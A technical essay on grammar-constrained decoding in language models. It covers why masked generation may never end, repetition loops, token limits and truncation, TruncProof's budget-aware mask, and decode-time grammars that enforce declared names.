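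If `+` has a probability of at most 0.5, the run ends with probability one, although at exactly 0.5 its average length is infinite. A mask can raise the probability of `+` above 0.5. Suppose the model can also write a variable, with probabilities of 0.3 for `+`, 0.2 for `1` and 0.5 for `x`. Both `1` and `x` close an expression, so the chance of closing is 0.7 and the average expression has 2.5 tokens. If a developer makes the format stricter by banning variables, the mask removes `x` and rescales the probabilities to 0.6 for `+` and 0.4 for `1`. A third of the runs then never end.

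Probabilistic grammars have the same problem, and linguists knew of it long before language models. Du and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Chi and Geman that the problem can't occur if the probabilities are maximum-likelihood estimates from a collection of finished sentences. As the ban on `x` shows, this result doesn't protect masked decoding, because the decoder rescales the probabilities that the model learned from finished texts.

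JSON without a schema can also nest without limit. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting failure in ordinary grammar masks. The mask allows the decoder to open another object but carries no information about how far away the ending is, so the decoder may keep opening objects and lists. If a schema limits the nesting depth, $D$ is fixed again and the finite-state argument applies.

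### Greedy decoding and filters

These calculations assume that the decoder samples from the whole masked distribution, but many decoders don't. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues showed in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) that such decoders can run forever even when the model itself ends with probability one. Booth and Thompson had studied in 1973 whether a random process for generating sentences stops, but Welleck and colleagues were the first to analyze how decoding methods affect this in neural language models.

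They first prove that a model ends with probability one if its internal state stays within a fixed range, for the same reason as in the Transformer case. They then construct a network that meets this condition but always ranks the end token last. With ordinary sampling, the end token's probability stays above a fixed floor at every step, so the decoder eventually draws it. A decoder that excludes even just the lowest-ranked token never draws the end token, so it never stops. Such decoders include top-k and top-p (nucleus) sampling, greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial texts at each step.

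The theorem shows only that such a network exists. Welleck and colleagues had several trained models continue sentences from Wikipedia to see whether they behave this way. They counted a run as non-terminating if it reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. The table gives the average percentage of such runs for two kinds of recurrent network.

| Decoding method | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
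|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Greedy | 12.35 | 1.53 |
| Beam search, 2 partial texts | 1.38 | 0.07 |
| Top-k with $k=2$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Top-p with $p=0.2$ | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The filters did much less harm than greedy decoding, even at these extreme settings. Welleck and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Under greedy decoding, 37.91% of its continuations were unfinished after 500 tokens. That limit is lower, so some continuations might have ended later.

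For top-k and top-p, Welleck and colleagues proposed always keeping the end token among the candidates. Its probability then never falls below what the model assigns it, so the run ends with probability one. For greedy decoding, they changed the model so that the end token's probability rises at every step. None of the GPT-2 runs reached the limit after this change, but the model became worse at predicting real text. Its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns less probability to the correct next token, rose from 20.92 to 27.25.

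At each step, the filter in a masked decoder should keep at least one token that brings the text closer to an ending. Keeping the end token is not enough, because the mask blocks it while the text is incomplete. The finite-state proof uses only the tokens along a shortest completion, and filtering can't lower the probability of a token that it keeps, so the proof still holds.

Applying the mask before the filter prevents dead ends but doesn't guarantee that generation will finish. In the digit list, the comma has a masked probability of 0.50 and the closing bracket has 0.33, so a greedy decoder picks the comma every time and the list never closes.

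Iturbide and colleagues later extended the analysis to masks. They treat a dead end as a third outcome, alongside finished and endless runs, and prove that generation stops with probability one exactly when endless runs have probability zero. A run that reaches a dead end counts as stopping, even though it produces no output.

### Repetition loops

In practice, a run that never ends is usually repeating itself. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this repetition in open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models worked on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, with no mask and up to about 30,000 tokens per response. A response counted as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

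At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), every reasoning model tested looped on some problems. Among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on that stronger model's outputs, the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, looped in 76% of its responses, and the one with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the model it learned from, looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

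Raising the temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely, removed most of the looping. But the small models' responses remained longer than their teacher's, so Pipis and colleagues regard temperature as a stopgap. They think the models loop because of what they failed to learn.

Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms for looping. In the first, a model faces a choice between a useful step that is hard to identify and an easy step that leads back to the same choice, such as restating a fact. Suppose the training texts take the useful step 70% of the time, but the model can't tell it apart from four wrong ones. Training then spreads the 70% over five options, which leaves 14% for each, while the easy step keeps its 30%. Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy step every time. A small Transformer they trained on a path-finding puzzle with these proportions did get stuck this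 way. At temperature 0 it solved 5.48% of the puzzles, while guessing would have solved 20%.

In the second mechanism, several steps are equally good, but the model gives the same one a slightly higher probability each time it comes back. In a version of the puzzle where the training paths took one of five branches at random, the model's first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. It solved 44% of the puzzles at temperature 0 and about 99% at higher temperatures.

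These results are for a toy problem, and Pipis and colleagues say that they don't capture everything that happens in real models. In the real traces, the model's probabilities look normal when a loop begins, but each repetition makes another more likely, so the chance of leaving the loop falls. If it fell like $1/(t+1)^2$, where $t$ counts the repetitions, half of all loops would last forever. In a Transformer that samples from the whole distribution, the chance can't fall below the fixed floor, so the loop ends eventually, though the floor may be so low that no user would ever see it end.

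The models in this study are small by current standards. Within each family, larger models looped less, so today's best models probably loop less on these problems. Pipis and colleagues suspect, however, that any model will loop on problems that are hard enough for it.

A mask does not prevent loops where the format allows free text. For example, if an agent's grammar takes effect only after the agent names a tool, the agent can repeat itself forever without naming one, so the constrained part never begins.

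### Endless white space

JSON allows any amount of white space between its symbols, so its grammar contains a loop. A decoder that has written `{` followed by ten thousand line breaks has broken no rule, and a short continuation would still complete the object. If the decoder keeps writing line breaks forever, it violates only the liveness part of the requirement that the run end with valid JSON.

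This happens in real systems. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* cites user reports of infinite white space in Outlines, an open-source engine, and similar reports about Ollama, a program for running models locally, and OpenAI's JSON mode. It adds that endless repetition under constraints is more common with smaller models.

Masking itself can produce the loop. Suppose the output must be a JSON object, but the model would most likely begin with "Sure, here is the record". Let the probabilities, which are invented for this example, be 0.97 for `Sure`, 0.002 for a line break and 0.0001 for an opening brace. The mask removes every token that can't begin a JSON object, leaving only the line break and the brace. After rescaling, the line break has a probability of about 95%. Once it is generated, the model has the same choice again.

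If these probabilities stayed the same, the decoder would write about twenty line breaks and then the brace. If each line break makes the next one more likely, as Pipis and colleagues observed for other repeated text, the brace may take far longer to appear. A greedy decoder would never write the brace unless it became more likely than the line break.

The developers of Outlines responded by allowing only a single space where the grammar had allowed any amount of white space. This is restrictive enforcement with a very small loss. The mask now forbids indented JSON, but white space between symbols carries no information, so the model can still express every record. The change removes only one of the loops in the automaton, though. A text field can still repeat a word, a number can gain digits and a list can gain items. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* notes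 that other repetition patterns remained. Removing every loop would require a limit on the length of every field and list, which makes the language finite.

### Measuring endless runs under a mask

A run that is cut off at a token limit may be endless or just long, so Collura and colleagues repeated a test with higher and higher limits. They gave several engines 100 prompts that ask for a JSON object with a given schema. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, at the lowest and highest of these limits.

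| Engine | Valid JSON, 512 tokens | Valid JSON, 4,096 tokens | Seconds per output, 512 tokens | Seconds per output, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Outlines | 95% | 95% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| SynCode | 99% | 99% | 7.5 | 63.5 |
| GenLM | 95.7% | 95.5% | 4.0 | 20.4 |

The extra tokens fixed almost none of the failed outputs. Collura and colleagues conclude that the decoders keep choosing allowed tokens without getting closer to an ending. The running times support this for some engines but not for others. If the five failures with Outlines had run endlessly, each would have used 3,584 more tokens at the higher limit, and the average time would have risen noticeably. It stayed the same, so those runs must have stopped early for some other reason. The same is true of Guidance.

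GenLM, which develops several candidate outputs in parallel, took five times as long at the higher token limit but produced no more valid JSON, as we would expect if a few runs never end. SynCode's time grew in proportion to the limit, so a large share of its runs probably used every available token, yet 99% of its outputs were valid. Trailing white space could explain this, because a complete object followed by any number of line breaks is still valid JSON.

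Collura and colleagues also count outputs that break the schema as evidence of the same problem. With SynCode, 20% of outputs were valid JSON but didn't fit the schema. These objects were complete, so a missing ending can't explain the failure. More likely, the mask allowed a larger language than the schema does.

Decoders are run with a token limit, so users rarely see generation that never ends. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) points out that existing grammar-constrained decoders can't ensure that they finish within a set number of tokens.

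## Token limits, truncation and forced termination

A token limit makes every run finite, but it doesn't make the output correct. If a counter outside the mask enforces the limit, the run stops there even if the output is incomplete. A mask that takes the limit into account from the first token can ensure that the output is complete by the time the run reaches the limit.

### A cut the mask does not foresee

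Suppose the run may stop after any token, because of a timeout, a lost connection or a counter that the mask ignores, and the caller receives the text so far. Let $L$ be the set of acceptable texts. As the comparison with supervisory control showed, every partial text that the mask permits must then be in $L$, and so must all its prefixes. The mask can therefore permit at most the set

$$L^\circ = \{\,x : \text{every prefix of } x \text{ is in } L\,\},$$

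where the prefixes of $x$ include $x$ itself and the empty text. This is the largest prefix-closed subset of $L$, because a text in any prefix-closed subset has all its prefixes in $L$. A mask that allows a token only if the text stays in $L^\circ$ permits all of it. So a requirement survives an arbitrary cut without any loss of acceptable texts only if $L$ is prefix-closed to begin with.

Iturbide and colleagues reach a matching result by treating a limit of $n$ tokens as a change to the model's next-token distribution, in which the end token gets probability 1 once the text has $n$ tokens. This corresponds to the `max_new_tokens` setting in Hugging Face's software for running open models. They prove that the outputs possible under some value of $n$ are exactly the partial texts that the decoder can reach. A requirement that has to hold under every limit must therefore hold for all of those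 partial texts.

This rule excludes no text that a ban on a phone number allows, since a text without the number has no prefix that contains it. For JSON objects, $L^\circ$ is empty because the empty text is not a JSON object. Exempting the empty text barely helps, because the first token would then have to be a complete object by itself. If the vocabulary has a token for `{}`, the mask could permit the empty object, perhaps followed by white space, and nothing else.

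The drawback of a format that stays valid after every cut is that a parser cannot detect truncation. JSON also allows a bare number as a whole text, so `1`, `14`, `145` and `1450` are all valid. If a cut turns `1450` into `14`, the caller receives a valid number that is about a hundred times too small, and a parser cannot detect the error. A JSON object is safer because a cut before its last brace always causes a parse error, so the caller knows that an object that parses is complete.

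### One record per line

Putting each record on its own line can limit how much data is lost to truncation. Suppose a model extracts 100 records of 40 tokens each, including the line break, and the limit is 3,010 tokens. If the output is a single JSON list, it stops inside the 76th record, and a strict parser rejects all of it. With one record per line, the program reading the output drops the unfinished last line and keeps 75 records.

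This works because the program uses only the text up to the last line break. Wherever the output is cut off, that text is a sequence of complete records, and an empty file counts as a sequence of zero records. Even a record that looks complete needs its line break, since `14` may be the beginning of `1450`.

The program still can't detect that 25 records are missing. A final line such as `{"end":true}` fixes this, because its absence shows that the file is incomplete. Truncation can still break requirements that span several records, such as a total over all of them.

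OpenAI requires the top level of a schema to be a single object, so its schema feature can't produce this format directly. A developer can instead put the records in a list inside the object and use a tolerant parser to recover the items completed before the cutoff. As with this format, truncation then loses at most one partly written record, plus everything the model had not yet reached.

### What providers do at the limit

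In the commercial services, the mask does not account for the token limit, so a response can be cut off before it is complete. OpenAI advertises Structured Outputs as removing the need to validate or retry badly formatted responses, and Anthropic says developers will see no more JSON parsing errors. Responses that reach the token limit are one of the exceptions mentioned earlier, and Anthropic advises retrying them with a higher limit.

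Each response includes a field that gives the reason generation stopped. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values for this field. The table compares the relevant ones with OpenAI's. OpenAI's two interfaces, Chat Completions and the newer Responses, report reaching the token limit differently.

| Why the run stopped | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The response was finished | `stop` | `end_turn` |
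| It reached the caller's token limit | `length` in Chat Completions; `incomplete` with the reason `max_output_tokens` in Responses | `max_tokens` |
| It filled the model's context window | The same values as for the token limit | `model_context_window_exceeded` |
| It produced a stop string chosen by the developer | `stop` in Chat Completions, as for a finished response | `stop_sequence` |

A developer can set a stop string (bottom row), which ends the run as soon as it appears. If that string is `}`, a nested record stops at the first inner closing brace. In Chat Completions, OpenAI reports `stop` both for this and for a complete object, so a developer who sets stop strings also has to check the text to see whether the object is complete.

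A truncated response counts as a successful request, so code that only catches errors will miss it. A program that reads the output as a stream may act on the first fields before it can detect the truncation, because Anthropic sends the stop reason only in a late event of the stream. When a tool call is cut off, Anthropic tells developers to retry the request with a higher token limit.

If a prose answer is cut off, the caller can send it back and ask the model to continue. This doesn't work well for an object under a schema, because the next response would again have to be a complete object. Anthropic also doesn't let developers combine JSON outputs with prefilling, which means supplying the beginning of the model's reply, so the caller has to generate the whole object again. By contrast, when Anthropic's own tools, such as web search, reach their limit of ten rounds per request, the service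 pauses the turn, and the caller can send it back to continue.

### Reasoning uses the same budget

OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the token limit covers a model's reasoning as well as its visible output, so a run can end before any visible output appears, and the caller still pays for it. The reasoning may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI recommends that developers starting out with these models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

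Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes `max_tokens` as a hard cap on thinking and response text combined, so a limit that is large enough for an answer without thinking is often too small when the model thinks first. In a loop of tool calls, the cap applies to each request separately and doesn't limit the total tokens in the turn.

Anthropic applies the grammar only to the model's direct output and leaves the thinking unconstrained, so the grammar can't stop the reasoning from using up the token limit before the answer begins. The caller can then receive no answer, even if a mask guarantees that the answer is at most 50 tokens long.

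The OpenAI forum post *GPT-5 mini returns incomplete response when using web_search_preview due to max_output_tokens limit* describes such a case. The request had a strict schema and a limit of 8,000 tokens, and asked the model to search the web for events in a Japanese city. The model used the tokens on reasoning and 15 to 20 web searches and returned no JSON. This is one user's report about an older, small model, but the failure follows directly from how the limit works.

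### A mask that knows the limit

Now suppose the mask knows that the run may contain at most $N$ tokens, counting the end token. Let $d(x)$ be the smallest number of further tokens, again counting the end token, that turn the text $x$ into a finished, permitted output. If the decoder has written $t$ tokens, it allows an ordinary token $v$ only if

$$t + 1 + d(xv) \le N.$$

The tokens written so far, the new token and the shortest ending after it must together fit within the limit. The mask still allows the end token when the text is already in $L$.

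The list of single digits can serve again as an example, with one character per token and a limit of 8 tokens. After a comma, the shortest ending is 3 tokens, made up of a digit, a closing bracket and the end token. After a closing bracket, only the end token remains.

| Text so far | Next token | Tokens written, with this one | Tokens still needed | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[1` | `,` | 3 | 3 | 6 | yes |
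| `[1,2` | `,` | 5 | 3 | 8 | yes |
| `[1,2,3` | `,` | 7 | 3 | 10 | no |
| `[1,2,3` | `]` | 7 | 1 | 8 | yes |

Three digits fit. After the third, the mask blocks the comma, so the decoder must emit the closing bracket and then the end token, which is the eighth token. If the mask did not account for the limit, the decoder might have drawn the comma and then another digit, and the counter would have stopped generation at `[1,2,3,4`.

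This mask never reaches a dead end. At every point, $t + d(x)$ is at most $N$, so a shortest ending still fits. The next token of that ending raises $t$ by one and lowers $d(x)$ by one, so the sum stays the same and the mask allows the token. The number of tokens left, $N - t$, falls at every step, so the run must end. If $d$ of the empty text is larger than $N$, no permitted output fits, and the decoder can report this before it generates anything.

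The mask is also exact for the bounded requirement, which, as shown earlier, is a safety property.

Far from the limit, the rule has no effect. Let the slack be $N - t - d(x)$, the number of tokens left beyond those needed for a shortest ending. Once the slack is zero, the mask allows only tokens that lie on a shortest ending. More than one token can qualify. For example, any digit can follow `[1,2,`, and the model still chooses which one.

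If the language is defined by a finite automaton whose transitions are labeled with tokens, $d$ is easy to compute. An accepting state needs only the end token, so its value is one. A state with a transition to an accepting state needs at most two tokens, and the other values are found by continuing backwards through the automaton. The decoder stores $d$ for each state and looks it up at run time.

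The distances must be in tokens, not characters, because tokens differ in length. If the vocabulary also contains `,2`, `,3` and so on as single tokens, the limit of 8 leaves room for five digits: `[`, `1`, `,2`, `,3`, `,4`, `,5`, `]` and the end token. A model that writes the comma and the digit separately can still fit only three.

### TruncProof

TruncProof, by Kato and Tarashima, builds such a mask for JSON. Nested lists and objects need a stack, so one number per state is not enough. The method uses an LL(1) parser, which reads text from left to right, chooses each grammar rule by looking at only the next word, and never backtracks. As in any top-down parser, its stack lists what must still appear in the text. Many other engines use bottom-up parsers, which make it harder to enumerate possible continuations.

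The work happens in two stages. Before generation, TruncProof computes two sets of costs with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths:

1. For each type of word in the grammar, such as a string, a number or a bracket, it finds the fewest tokens that finish the word from each state of the word's automaton.
2. For each larger symbol, such as a list or an object, it finds the cheapest way to build one out of words.

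This takes about five seconds. During generation, TruncProof adds the number of tokens needed to finish the current word to the number needed for everything left on the stack, and blocks a token if the total exceeds the remaining token budget. It checks sequences of up to two words, so a token that covers two words, like `,3`, remains available.

TruncProof's estimate of the tokens still needed can be slightly too high, because it counts the tokens for most of the remaining words separately. After `{"a":[1`, for example, the text still needs `]` and `}`. If the vocabulary contains `]}` as one token, the text may need one token fewer than estimated. The mask may then forbid a text that would just have fit within the limit, but it never allows one that can't finish within it, because every estimate corresponds to an actual sequence of tokens.

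Kato and Tarashima tested it on 100 tasks in which a model turns a short description into a JSON object with a given schema. Earlier work had allowed 400 tokens per task, about six times the average length of the reference answers. Kato and Tarashima limited each task to 1.1 times the length of its reference answer, which left six or seven spare tokens on average. The table gives the percentages of outputs that parse as JSON, fit the schema, and match the reference object exactly.

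| Decoder | Gemma2-2B: parses | fits schema | exact match | Llama2-7B: parses | fits schema | exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, greedy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Outlines, greedy | 36 | 33 | 22 | 18 | 13 | 4 |
| SynCode, greedy | 4 | 3 | 0 | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| XGrammar, greedy | 5 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| TruncProof, greedy | 100 | 62 | 21 | 100 | 51 | 2 |
| TruncProof, beam search | 100 | 85 | 37 | 100 | 67 | 29 |
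| TruncProof, tree search | 100 | 86 | 58 | 100 | 70 | 41 |

The other engines failed mainly because the models put line breaks and indentation in their JSON, which used up the few spare tokens. Telling the models to write compactly helped little. With this instruction, SynCode's share of valid outputs on Gemma rose from 4% to 6%, and Outlines' share fell from 36% to 17%.

TruncProof's design guarantees that 100% of its outputs parse, but with greedy decoding this did not make more of them correct. It got 21% of the objects exactly right on Gemma, against 22% for Outlines, and 2% on Llama 2, against 4%. A greedy decoder still uses tokens on indentation at the start, and the mask intervenes only when the remaining tokens are just enough to close the object, which leaves no room for the content.

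Monte Carlo tree search fixes part of this by trying out possible continuations before committing to a token. Kato and Tarashima ran 20 trials per token. Each trial completed the text greedily under the mask and scored the result by its probability under the unmasked model. Text that wastes tokens early and has to close abruptly scores low, which steers the search toward a compact layout. Exact matches rose to 58% on Gemma and 41% on Llama 2.

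Beam search also helped TruncProof, but it made SynCode and XGrammar worse. On Gemma, the share of valid outputs fell to 1% for both. Beam search looks for probable texts, and under SynCode the model assigned higher probability to the truncated texts than to the correct answers, so the search favored them. Under TruncProof, outputs that hit the limit were less probable than the correct answers, so the search tended to avoid them.

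Tree search makes TruncProof much slower. On Gemma, TruncProof took 25.7 milliseconds per token with greedy decoding, 3.9 more than the model without a mask, and 518 with tree search. At those rates, a 70-token object would take about 2 seconds with greedy decoding and 36 with tree search. Where the operator can raise the token limit, doing so usually takes less compute than tree search.

Llama 2 (2023) and Gemma 2 (2024) are much smaller than current models. A stronger model would probably follow the instruction to write compactly and get more objects right. The syntax guarantee doesn't depend on the model. Neither does the cause of the wrong content, since the limit doesn't affect a greedy decoder's choices until the mask starts to block the tokens it would otherwise pick.

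### Ways to force an ending

A budgeted mask is one of several ways to make a run end. The crudest is to insert the end token at the limit, regardless of the text so far, which is how Iturbide and colleagues model a limit. This breaks the rule that the end token may only follow a complete text, and the caller gets the same text as with plain truncation. The only difference is in how the ending is recorded. If the system records the inserted token as a normal ending, the caller can no longer tell from the record that something went wrong.

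The decoder can instead steer the output to the shortest valid closing, but it has to start while enough tokens remain to complete it. An application can also add the closing after the output is cut off, outside the token count, though it may have to delete something first. For example, it must remove the last comma from `[1,2,` before adding the bracket.

For reasoning models, the decoder can end the reasoning phase by inserting the marker that separates it from the answer. The term for this, budget forcing, comes from the work on s1, an open reasoning model from 2025. Budget forcing keeps reasoning from using up the tokens needed for the answer. Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens and the developer wants to keep 500 for the answer. If the decoder inserts the marker after at most 7,499 tokens of reasoning, at least 500 tokens remain, and a budgeted mask can keep the answer within them. Together,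 the two guarantee a complete, valid answer within the limit, as long as some valid answer has at most 500 tokens.

This guarantee needs a hard limit on reasoning, which developers can't count on from commercial services. With older Claude models, developers could set a number of thinking tokens below the overall limit, but Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls that number a target rather than a strict cap. Models from Claude 4.7 on reject the setting and use an effort level instead, which Anthropic describes as soft guidance that doesn't guarantee a token count. At high effort, the model is more likely to reach the overall cap. The only hard control is then that cap, which covers thinking and answer together, and masking the answer doesn't control how many of those tokens the thinking uses.

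| What the decoder forces | What the caller receives | Does a JSON parser notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The end token, at any point | The text so far | Yes, if the object is incomplete |
| The shortest valid closing | A complete object that may lack content | No |
| The end of the reasoning phase | An answer based on unfinished reasoning | No |

### Valid output with missing content

Suppose a model copies a patient's allergies from a letter into a record, and the letter lists penicillin, latex and peanuts. If the token limit cuts the output off after `{"allergies":["penicillin",`, parsing fails and the application can try again. With a forced closing, the caller receives `{"allergies":["penicillin"]}`. This is valid JSON and fits the schema, so neither check detects that latex and peanuts are missing.

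Tool calls carry the same risk. Suppose a tool deletes invoices and takes an optional filter, and the model is writing `{"delete":"invoices","where":{"year":2019}}`. If the token limit forces the object to close after the first field, the call becomes `{"delete":"invoices"}`, which deletes every invoice. If the output had been cut off without closing the object, it would not have parsed and the tool would not have run.

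The results for Gemma show roughly how often one kind of error turns into another. Since there were 100 tasks, we can turn the percentages into counts, assuming that every exact match also fits its schema.

| Decoder | Doesn't parse | Parses, breaks the schema | Fits the schema, differs from the reference | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines, greedy | 64 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| TruncProof, greedy | 0 | 38 | 41 | 21 |
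| TruncProof, tree search | 0 | 14 | 28 | 58 |

An application that checks outputs against the schema would catch 67 bad outputs from Outlines and let through 11 that pass the check but aren't exact matches. With TruncProof and greedy decoding, it would catch 38 and let through 41 such mismatches, with almost the same number of exact matches. On Llama 2, the number of mismatches let through rises from 9 to 49. Some of these may be acceptable, since a text field worded differently counts as a mismatch, and others may contain model errors unrelated to the token limit. It therefore isn't possible to tell from these counts how many errors the forced closing caused, but far more of the mismatches now pass every automatic check.

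A stricter mask would make this worse. TruncProof enforces only JSON syntax, so a forced closing often leaves out a required field, which a schema check detects. If the mask also enforced the schema, it would reserve tokens for every required field and fill each with the shortest allowed value, such as an empty string or a single digit. All 38 outputs that broke the schema would then pass the check, with any missing price replaced by, say, 0.

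OpenAI warns of a related effect that can occur without a token limit. Because the model always tries to follow the schema, it may invent values when the input is unrelated to it. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty parameters or a fixed sentence for such inputs. It also lets developers make a field optional in practice by allowing `null`. A forced closing can also fill fields with `null`, if every field allows it and the decoder is built to prefer it. The length rule alone doesn't ensure this, because `null` and `0` may each be one token long.

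### Telling the caller that the limit was binding

These errors need not go unreported. The decoder can detect when the limit changed the output and flag it, so the caller can discard the result, as with a truncated one, or use it with care.

The decoder can report this precisely. At each step, it first draws a token using the mask that ignores the limit. If the token fails the length test, the decoder sets a flag, discards the token and draws again. By the same argument as for the end token, redrawing gives every output the probability it would have under the budgeted mask. In the list example, drawing `]` after `[1,2,3` ends the output normally, while drawing a comma there sets the flag. Checking only whether the run came close to the limit would not distinguish these two cases.

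I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it requires services to change how they report status. A run that closes under a budgeted mask ends with an ordinary end token, so existing status fields would show it as finished. The service would need a new status value for these runs and another for reasoning that it cut short. Anthropic already advises developers to add a notice to truncated text so readers know it is incomplete.

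A status field is also easy to lose. The program that receives the response may check the field but store only the JSON in a database, after which the truncated allergy list looks like a complete one. The flag is more likely to survive inside the record, for example as a final `"cut_short"` field that the decoder fills in instead of the model. The mask has to reserve a few tokens for this field.

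Even then, the flag doesn't tell the caller what is missing. It also misses omissions that the model makes by itself. If the prompt mentions the limit and the model leaves out two allergies to save space, the decoder never overrides a sampled token, so it has nothing to flag. The signal itself can also be absent. In the forum post *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a developer reported in 2025 that GPT-5 responses that had reached the limit came back without the reason that OpenAI's interface is supposed to give, while the same requests to GPT-4.1 returned it. Tests with GPT-5 mini in the same discussion did return the reason, so the fault was not general. Such a fault does little harm when a JSON object is incomplete, because the parser still fails, but after a forced closing the flag may be the only sign that anything is missing.

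## Requirements on meaning that a mask can enforce

A mask can enforce some requirements on meaning as strictly as it enforces matching brackets. For example, the rule that a program may use only names it has declared concerns what the names refer to, yet a decoder can enforce it by keeping a list of declared names. The earlier theorem requires only that the decoder can decide, from the text so far and whatever it knows in advance, whether some continuation complies. A grammar need not be able to express the rule.

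Researchers have built masks of this kind for declared names, types, equivalence to a given program, and some classes of error in C. Deciding which tokens to allow is easy for names. No algorithm can always decide this exactly for the other three, so those systems approximate.

### Declared names and the copy language

A small model asked to write a program in TileLang, a language for GPU code, produced the line `T.gemm(ictensor_q_newQ, B_shared, C_local)`. The line parses, but the program never declares `ictensor_q_newQ`. Zhang and colleagues call this a ghost reference. Larger models make such errors too, often because they follow the conventions of a similar language. DeepSeek-V4-Flash repeatedly wrote `T.Buffer`, which is from a related language, instead of TileLang's `T.Tensor`.

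No context-free grammar generates exactly the programs in which every reference names an earlier declaration. Zhang and colleagues prove this in the tradition of a 1962 result by Floyd about the programming language ALGOL 60:

1. Suppose such a grammar exists, and that names can be any string of the letters `a` and `b`.
2. Keep only the programs of the form `decl(w); use(v)`, where `w` and `v` are names. A finite automaton can recognise this form, and filtering a context-free language with a finite automaton leaves a context-free language.
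3. Each of these programs declares a single name, so `v` must equal `w`.
4. Replace the fixed text around the names with a single `#`. The result is the set of all strings $w\#w$, known as the copy language, and it would also have to be context-free.
5. By a standard theorem, the copy language is not context-free, so the grammar in step 1 can't exist.

The stack of a pushdown automaton gives some intuition for step 5. The automaton can store the first name on its stack, but it reads the stack from the top, so the letters come back in reverse order. It can therefore check that the second name is the first one backwards, but not that the two are the same. The argument needs two different letters because with only one, the order would not matter.

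A decoder that keeps a list of declared names can check that each name is declared before it is used. After `decl(abba);`, the text `use(ab` is viable because a declared name begins with `ab`, but `use(b` is not. So it can be easy to decide whether a prefix is viable even when no context-free grammar can express the rule.

### Grammars that change during generation

Zhang and colleagues enforce the rule with what they call decode-time grammars. The decoder keeps a symbol table, which lists each declared name with its kind and other attributes, and generates the program one region at a time:

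1. When generation reaches a place where a name must appear, the decoder looks up the names that fit, such as all buffers in shared memory.
2. It inserts them into the grammar as alternatives, for example `("A_shared" | "B_shared")`.
3. XGrammar compiles the resulting grammar into a mask, and the model chooses among the names.
4. When the model completes a declaration, the decoder adds the new name to the table before the next region starts.

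Names declared inside a block are removed from the table when the block ends. Each region therefore has an ordinary context-free grammar, which depends on the text already generated.

Under the main theorem, three conditions together ensure that every completed output refers only to declared names. Every place where a reference can occur must use such a lookup, every lookup must return at least one name, and every returned name must be declared. The guarantee holds because each reference in the output must be one of the alternatives that the decoder inserted.

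The second condition matters when no suitable name has been declared. An exact mask would prevent the model from starting a reference there, since no name could complete it. Zhang and colleagues' system instead falls back to a grammar that allows any identifier, so generation can continue but the guarantee is lost at that position.

The theorem also assumes that the engine's mask matches the written grammar exactly. This is a risk because small details of notation can change what a rule allows. If the decoder left out the inner parentheses in `"T.gemm(" ("A" | "B") ")"`, the rule would allow `T.gemm(A` and `B)` as two separate alternatives. When Zhang and colleagues tested the constructs that their lookups insert, XGrammar accepted all 90 valid strings and rejected all 772 invalid ones. For whole programs, the proof also assumes that the decoder extracts every declaration correctly.

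### Why precompiled grammars are not enough

An engine could try to avoid compiling grammars during generation by preparing many in advance and switching between them. Zhang and colleagues prove that no finite collection can do this exactly. They assume that each prepared grammar offers a fixed set of names at a reference, and they let the switching rule be arbitrary. They call a system sound if it never allows an undeclared name, and non-blocking if it never blocks a declared one. (This is not the sense that "non-blocking" has in supervisory control.)

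When a program has declared one name and is about to use it, soundness and non-blocking together force the set of allowed names to contain exactly that name. After a declaration of `x1`, for example, the set must be {`x1`}. There are infinitely many possible names but only finitely many prepared sets, so the collection must lack the required set for some name.

If only $n$ names were possible, $2^n$ grammars would be enough, one for each set of declared names. For 20 names, that is about a million grammars. The result doesn't apply when all the names are known before generation starts. For example, a database's columns don't change while the model writes a query, so a single grammar compiled for that database is enough.

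### What the name masks achieved

The table compares two masks that differ only in how they treat references. One allows any identifier, and the other allows only names from the symbol table. P4 is a language for programming network equipment.

| Test | Model | Any identifier | Names from the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TileLang program compiles | Qwen3-0.6B | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| TileLang program compiles | gpt-oss-20B | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
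| TileLang program compiles | Qwen3.5-27B (distilled) | 0 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| SQL query returns the right rows | Qwen3-0.6B | 0 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| P4 program compiles | Qwen3-0.6B | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Every failure in the "any identifier" column involved a ghost reference. None of the failures in the last column did.

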